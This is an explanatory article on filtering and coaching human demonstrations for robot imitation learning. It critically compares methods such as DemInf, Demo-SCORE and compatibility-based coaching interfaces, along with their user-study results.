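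DemInf compresses states and short sequences of actions into a few numbers, estimates each moment's contribution from its nearest neighbours in the dataset, and averages the contributions over each demonstration. It then removes whole demonstrations, because removing single moments could discard ones that are hard to predict but essential to the task, such as the instant a gripper closes.

In robomimic's can-moving task, policies trained on the filtered data did over 10% better than those trained on all the data. On one real task, placing a pen in a cup, training on all the data worked slightly better than training on the best half. DemInf can also favor long pauses, because a motionless robot is easy to predict.

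Hejna's team also tested Gandhi's compatibility score, using a policy trained on the entire dataset in place of the base policy. The score worked well on two real-robot tasks in which half the demonstrations contained deliberate mistakes. On crowdsourced data, it and the other earlier methods were often only slightly better than random selection. The comparison is not quite fair to the original score, because it removes the trusted first demonstrator the score depends on.

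### Letting the robot's own results decide

Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) introduced Demo-SCORE in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*. Unlike the measures so far, it checks whether a strategy works when the robot tries it. The team trains a policy on all the demonstrations and runs it at several stages of training, recording each success and failure. A small classifier learns to predict from the robot's state whether a run will succeed. The team then discards the demonstrations with low average predicted success and trains a new policy on the rest.

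They tested Demo-SCORE on mixtures of human and scripted square-nut demonstrations, all of them successful. Filtering raised the average success rate from 79.9% to 94.4%. Keeping every demonstration and adding the robot's own successful runs gave 88.2%. With only 10 runs at each of the earlier stages of training, Demo-SCORE still reached 92.0%. On four real tasks, it raised the success rate by 15 to 40 percentage points.

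In one of these tasks, the robot had to pick a strawberry from a cluttered plate, and Demo-SCORE tended to discard demonstrations that approached the strawberry from above. People can easily pick up a strawberry this way, but the robot often failed when it copied them. Because Demo-SCORE doesn't use any demonstrator's habits as the standard, it could accept the better grip that Gandhi's formula would reject. However, it requires running an imperfect policy on the robot, and it needs at least some successes to learn from. It can also narrow the range of situations a policy is trained on, so Chen's team recommend it for final training on a particular task and not for pretraining.

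Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, wanted to measure data quality without a trained policy or trial runs. They apply a Fourier transform to the path of the robot's gripper and add up the power across all frequencies. They reason that an unsteady hand adds high frequencies, so a lower total should mean a smoother demonstration. Ranking a dataset took 10 seconds, compared with 300 minutes for DemInf.

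When the team removed the lowest-ranked half of the data in eight experiments, the average success rate rose from 58% to 74%, compared with 71% using DemInf and 72% using human quality labels. Most of the benefit came from a dataset recorded by 15 non-experts, where success on the can task rose from 31% to 86% in one version of the experiment. On robomimic's square nut, the corresponding rise was only from 87% to 90%. These experiments used diffusion policies, a newer type that can represent several strategies, and on this task they lost little from training on the unfiltered data.

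The published formula does not measure smoothness, however. By Parseval's theorem, the power summed over all frequencies equals the number of time steps multiplied by the sum of the squared positions. Two recordings that contain the same positions in different orders therefore get the same total, even if one is smooth and the other jumps back and forth. A recording scores worse if it is longer or farther from the origin. Unless the team's code weights the frequencies in a way the formula omits, the metric may work mainly because unskilled people are slow. In robomimic's square-nut data, Belkhale's team counted about 350 steps per demonstration for the worst pair of operators and 190 for the best. Sojib's team compared their metric with path length and jerkiness, but not with duration.

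### Larger pretrained policies

Poor demonstrations can still lower a robot's success rate even when its policy has been pretrained on many tasks. Sojib's team asked five older adults at a retirement facility to teach a robot to open a microwave, and used each person's 15 to 20 demonstrations to fine-tune π0.5, a large pretrained policy. After fine-tuning on all of a person's demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 15% of trials on average. Success rose to 27% when the team removed the 40% of demonstrations with the worst DemInf scores, and to 38% when they used the new metric instead. Because each policy learned from only one person, these results are evidence about poor control rather than conflicts between people.

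In *Imperfection for Precision*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026) found similar harm from mixing sources. They fine-tuned π0.5 on precise demonstrations, collected by controlling the robot remotely, and then added less precise ones recorded with a handheld gripper. The success rate fell from 48.3% to 33.3% for inserting a computer power connector and from 78.3% to 25.0% for plugging in a two-stage cable. It fell only from 81.7% to 75.0% on a sorting task that required less precision.

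The same imprecise demonstrations became useful when Wei's team changed how the policy learned from them. π0.5 produces an action by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. At high noise it relies mostly on its visual input and instructions, and at low noise it works out the details of the movement. The team used the imprecise data only at high noise levels, and success rose to 73.3% on the connector and 90.0% on the cable. An equal number of additional precise demonstrations gave 75.0% and 91.7%. On the connector task, giving the imprecise data less weight never beat leaving it out. A filter that accepts or rejects each action would have discarded information that helped nearly as much as additional precise demonstrations.

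There is less evidence about differences between competent people. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) reports that differences in speed between experts can interfere with policy learning, and that correcting for speed improves performance substantially. The correction doesn't suit tasks such as table tennis, where speed is part of the skill.

Large collections have had mixed effects. Karamcheti co-authored DROID, a dataset of 76,000 robot demonstrations from 13 institutions, and OpenVLA, a pretrained robot policy. According to Hejna and colleagues, OpenVLA's developers sharply reduced DROID's weight in training because the data hurt performance. But *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) cites the DROID team's finding that training with DROID raised success by 22 percentage points in familiar conditions and 17 in unfamiliar ones, compared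 with the next best alternative. A subset of the same size with fewer scenes did worse in unfamiliar conditions, so a wider range of scenes seems to help, even if differences in how people demonstrate may not.

Nobody has isolated the effect of the number of demonstrators. Robomimic's comparison changed the number of people, their skill and the amount of data at once, and Gandhi's team added one operator at a time. Amirian's team cite an earlier study in which pooling several operators' data made a single task harder to learn, while pooling across many tasks overcame the problem. They also report that no controlled study of pretraining robots on first-person video has varied the number of people while holding the hours of data fixed. Their dataset would allow such a study, since it has 10,124 hours of first-person video from 12,227 people and is labeled by contributor.

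## Coaching people while they demonstrate

A filter can only discard demonstrations that someone has already spent time recording. Gandhi and colleagues therefore also used the compatibility score to coach people as they record. Participants first read a description of the task and practise three times. The interface then takes them through these steps:

1. They watch five of the base demonstrator's recordings to learn that person's style.
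2. They record a demonstration in the same style. An indicator shows green while their actions are compatible with the base policy and red when they are not.
3. If more than 5% of the steps have a compatibility of 0, the program rejects the demonstration.
4. After a rejection, the program replays the three stretches with the lowest average compatibility, along with a base demonstration that passes through similar situations.
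5. They try again, and continue until they have recorded enough accepted demonstrations. The program then retrains the policy on the old and new data together.

The base demonstrations of the round-nut task average 87 steps. In a demonstration of that length, five fully incompatible steps are enough to reject it. An action that differs only moderately from the base policy's prediction scores above 0, so it doesn't count towards the limit.

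### Three user studies

The team compared this informed condition with a naive one, in which people practised but saw no sample recordings and got no feedback. They then trained a separate policy for each person on the base demonstrations plus that person's own.

For the round-nut task, 16 people controlled a simulated arm through a web browser. The team assigned them at random to one of the two conditions, and each gave ten successful demonstrations. For the simulated hammer task, four people gave five demonstrations in the naive condition and then five in the informed condition.

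In the food plating task, a real robot arm held a pan and had to slide a fried egg onto a plate whose position varied. Four people moved the arm by hand, again giving five naive demonstrations and then five informed ones. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Task | Participants | Base policy | Naive | Naive, filtered afterwards | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round Nut | 16, in two groups | 13.3 | 9.6 | 9.7 | 15.7 |
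| Hammer Placement | 4, naive first | 24.7 | 20.8 | 22.0 | 31.8 |
| Food plating | 4, naive first | 60.0 | 30.0 | – | 85.0 |

On every task, naive demonstrations made the policy worse on average and informed ones made it better. Filtering the naive data afterwards recovered very little. A filter only removes incompatible actions, whereas a coached person supplies compatible ones for the same situations.

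The plating results show most clearly how styles conflict. The base demonstrator always lifted the pan and tipped it forward. Some naive participants moved the pan to the side and tipped it sideways, which also got the egg onto the plate. A policy trained on both styles moved sideways and forward at once, and failed.

Results varied widely among participants. On the round-nut task, six of the eight informed participants improved on the base policy, compared with one of the eight naive participants. One of those six improvements, from 13.3% to 14.0%, was only one extra success in 150 trials. Still, if coaching had no effect, a rank test would find a gap this large between the groups less than one time in 20.

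Gandhi's team also illustrate the benefit with one person from each group. The informed participant made 14 incompatible moves and had a policy success rate of 25.3%, compared with 95 moves and 7.3% for the naive participant. But 25.3% was the best result in the informed group, so this example exaggerates the typical benefit. The gap between these two people is 18 points, about three times the average gap of 6.1.

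On the hammer task, the base policy scored 24.7%. Coaching raised three people's results, from 8.0% to 28.0%, 33.3% to 52.7% and 4.0% to 11.3%, while the fourth person's fell slightly, from 38.0% to 35.3%. The paper describes uncoached collection as "unequivocally" worse than the base policy, but two of the four people improved the policy without coaching, to 33.3% and 38.0%. The person who reached 11.3% with coaching still left the policy much worse than it started.

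Participants found the procedure slightly harder with coaching. On a five-point scale, informed participants rated it 0.37 points harder to understand, 0.30 points more mentally demanding and 0.20 points harder to succeed at, averaged over the three tasks.

### When people only intervene

The team also tried the interface with a version of DAgger in which a person watches the robot, takes over when it seems stuck and then hands back control. Participants helped the robot complete the round-nut task five times without coaching and then five times with it. The paper's text reports three participants, but its results table lists four.

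Coaching raised the success rate for three of the four people, from 24.0% to 25.3%, from 18.0% to 23.3% and from 29.3% to 32.7%. For the other person it fell from 31.3% to 21.3%. The average was 25.7% both with and without coaching, so there was no overall gain, although the paper describes the gains as smaller than those from full demonstrations.

Even without coaching, these interventions seem to have helped more than coached demonstrations did. The policies averaged 25.7% after five assisted runs, compared with 15.7% after ten full demonstrations from informed participants. The base demonstrations came from a proficient operator in both cases, but there were few participants. A likely reason, which also motivates DAgger, is that people step in where the policy is failing. They also leave it alone where it already works, so they have fewer chances to contradict it.

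### Coaching or practice?

In both four-person studies, everyone did the naive condition first. They had already given five demonstrations before the informed condition, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Reversing the order for half the participants would have helped separate the effect of practice from the effect of the informed condition. The round-nut study avoids this problem by using separate groups, but its informed participants had to repeat rejected demonstrations, which also gave them extra practice.

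Coaching seems to have done more than give participants practice at the plating task. People usually get faster at a task as they repeat it, but these participants slowed down to match the base demonstrator's slower style. Their demonstrations averaged 264 steps in the naive condition and 278 in the informed condition, compared with the base demonstrator's 307.

Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) later tested practice directly in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, randomly dividing 20 novices into two groups of ten. Everyone gave 30 demonstrations of picking up a prism, practised 90 more times and then gave 30 new demonstrations. During practice, one group wore a headset that displayed a tube around the recommended path, a guide to the grip angle and a speed bar. Neither group had these cues during the final 30 demonstrations.

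Policies trained on the coached group's demonstrations improved from 14% success to 75%. Those trained on the other group's went from 17% to 15% after 90 rounds of unguided practice. The benefit carried over to a cube that the coached group had not practised on with the cues. Their policies succeeded in 91% of trials with it, compared with 25% for the other group's. Two months later, with no further training, the coached group demonstrated picking up five kinds of fruit. Policies trained on these demonstrations succeeded 85% of the time on average, compared with 46% for the other group's.

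This makes practice less likely to be the main explanation for the 2022 results but doesn't rule it out. Sun's participants picked up real objects with their own hands while a headset tracked the movement, so they had no robot controls to master. Practice may matter more for someone steering a robot arm with a keyboard.

It is also unclear which part of the 2022 interface helped. Informed participants saw sample recordings, live signals and replays of their mistakes, and no experiment tested these separately. Five sample recordings might have been enough to show someone how to tip the pan forward. If so, a project could get most of the benefit from a short video, without calculating compatibility. Rejection may also have helped by itself, because it kept incompatible demonstrations out of the dataset. It would be useful to test rejecting the same demonstrations without giving people an explanation.

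### Whose style becomes the standard

The interface teaches everyone the first demonstrator's habits, as in the cereal-and-milk example from Gandhi's team. A newcomer who prefers to pour the milk first reaches for it while the bowl is empty. The base policy's training data covers this situation well, and the policy predicts a reach for the cereal, so the newcomer's action scores 0 and the indicator turns red. If enough steps conflict this way, the program rejects the demonstration and shows the newcomer how to pour the cereal first.

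The team replies that the paper deals with tasks where the order of movements makes no difference, such as those where the arm can move across or down first. They argue that the interface lets people who do have a preference make an informed choice, because someone who knows that their way conflicts with the existing data can decide whether it is worth recording more demonstrations of it. Without feedback, they might not find out about the conflict until the robot failed.

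Knowing about the conflict is useful, but people cannot act on it in the interface the team tested, because it rejects their demonstrations. The team leaves an override for future work, and an override alone would not solve the problem. Adding ten milk-first demonstrations to 30 cereal-first ones would produce the kind of mixed dataset that the compatibility score is meant to prevent. The newcomer would need a separate policy, or one that can learn both methods without mixing them.

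Some newer policies can do this. At their two-month follow-up, Sun and colleagues asked participants to pick up an object behind an obstacle, giving 30 demonstrations that passed the obstacle on the left and 30 on the right. They trained a diffusion policy on each person's 60 demonstrations. The policies from the coached group went left in 42.5% of trials and right in 57.5%, and succeeded in 48.5% overall, compared with 24.5% for the uncoached group. So people can be consistent within each route without all using the same one. This requires a full set of demonstrations for every route, and the experimenters had specified both routes in advance.

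Another option is to base the standard on what the robot needs. *EgoHumanoid* (2026), a project that trains humanoid robots on recordings of people, has written guidelines for demonstrators. These include keeping hands and wrists at consistent angles, because otherwise nearly identical images come with conflicting actions. Demonstrators are also supposed to keep their hands visible to the camera, even when this feels less natural. These rules restrict personal style too, but the reasons for them apply to every demonstrator.

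### Other kinds of guidance

Several systems warn people about movements the robot cannot make, which matters when they record demonstrations with their hands or a handheld gripper and no robot is present. *ARCap* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines a headset display with vibrations to help novices stay within the robot's limits and avoid collisions. *FeasibleCap* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the headset with a phone mounted on the gripper. Sixty times a second, the phone checks whether the robot could reach the current position, move its joints fast enough and avoid hitting itself. A virtual arm on the screen turns green, yellow or red to show the result. The system increased the share of demonstrations that a robot could replay, especially for tossing objects, where small differences in speed matter.

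A movement that the robot can replay may still be hard for a policy to learn. Sun's team had ten more novices practise and record with ARCap's warnings on. Policies trained on their demonstrations succeeded in 20% of trials with the prism, 27% with the cube and none on a longer task with two objects. Policies from the group that had trained with the path, grip and speed cues, and then recorded without help, succeeded in 75%, 91% and 55%. The robot could replay every demonstration from both groups. Because the two kinds of guidance differed in content as well as timing, the comparison doesn't show that training beforehand is better than live feedback in general. In *ARMADA* (2024), which measured replay success, people kept some of their skill after the live display disappeared but did better with it on.

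*EgoGuide* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) encourages variety instead of similarity in demonstrations. Before each recording, a headset displays three scores for how much the current camera views and hand position differ from those already in the dataset. The demonstrator can then move the objects or start from a different position. They can also begin recording halfway through the task, so that its later stages have varied starting points too.

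With 200 demonstrations of sorting peppers into trays, this guidance raised the success rate of a fine-tuned π0.5 policy from 10% to 50%. Without guidance, the policy needed 400 demonstrations to reach 50%. On a task that involved putting garlic in a drawer, the policy had no complete successes in 20 trials after training on 400 unguided demonstrations, but a 50% success rate after training on 400 guided ones. The guidance added about four seconds per demonstration.

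This doesn't contradict the 2022 method, which requires consistent actions only in familiar situations. But the 2022 interface never directs people towards unfamiliar situations, whereas Xu's team do. A combined system could request a new starting position, then check the person's movements once the arm is in a familiar situation.

Gandhi's team also suggested giving feedback in words, such as telling someone to reach across first. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (Narayanan, Shahapurkar et al., 2026) describes a system that writes such advice after each demonstration, using video and robot measurements. In a test on 100 recordings, the system caught 24 of 28 failures and wrongly flagged two of the 72 successes. It took 43 seconds per recording, or about 20 if it began analyzing during the demonstration, compared with 15 seconds for a human expert.

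Three novices then tried the system. On a task that involved passing an object between the robot's hands, the one who received feedback succeeded in 87% of attempts, compared with 67% and 53% for the two who received none. With so few people, the difference could reflect individual ability. The team did not train any policies on the demonstrations, so it is unknown whether the feedback would help a robot learn.

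### Inefficient movements that policies copy

Even a successful demonstration can teach a robot bad habits. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, which draws on more than 200,000 hours of robot data collection, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) notes that delayed video, awkward controls and limited reach often force operators to pause, take detours or correct themselves. To find out how much of this behavior a policy learns, the team fine-tuned π0.5 on four sets of 100 demonstrations of moving blocks with two arms. The four sets had pauses and detours in 0%, 20%, 50% and 80% of their demonstrations.

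The average path of the robot's wrist was 21.5 cm longer in the most contaminated set of demonstrations than in the cleanest, and the trained policy's path grew by 19.4 cm. The policy therefore reproduced about 90% of the extra distance from detours, but only about 45% of the extra jerkiness. The time to finish the task rose by 29%, from 25.3 to 32.6 seconds. These results come from one task and one type of policy, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

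The team recommends judging demonstrations on path length, continuity and duration as well as success. For the 2022 interface, this advice matters most when choosing the base demonstrator, because if that person takes detours, the interface will coach everyone else to take them.

A longer path is sometimes useful, though. In another Maniformer experiment, the robot had to pick up a block outside its initial view with whichever arm was nearer. When operators already knew where the block was and reached straight for it, the policy trained on their demonstrations chose the correct arm about half the time, no better than guessing. When operators first made the robot lean over and look, the policy chose correctly in all 30 trials. A rule favoring short demonstrations would have removed the looking movement that the policy needed to learn the task.

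Demonstrations can also conflict because of differences between robots. If two robots have different zero positions for a joint, the same recorded numbers describe different postures. The Maniformer team added such errors to their data. A policy trained on 25 correct and 75 shifted demonstrations completed the precise part of a test-tube task in 66.7% of trials, about the same as the 63.3% with entirely correct data. With no correct demonstrations, success fell to between 20% and 27%. When the robot running the policy was miscalibrated, all 30 trials failed. Coaching people would not fix these errors, and a compatibility score might not distinguish a calibration error from a difference in style.

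### Robots that ask for help

Better demonstrations raise a robot's success rate, but its developers still have to decide when it is good enough to use. Karamcheti told Georgia Tech in August 2026 that the returns diminish, so he would rather plan for the failures. If designers know that a person will always be near the robot, they can arrange its tasks so that the person can step in. A robot that attempts 200 tasks a day would need help about ten times at a 95% success rate and about twice at 99%.

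Karamcheti also said he was bothered by online videos of humanoid robots folding laundry with nobody around. He wants the robot to ask for help itself. The 2022 intervention test came close to this, and its policies improved for every participant, coached or not, but the person had to watch the robot and notice when it was stuck.
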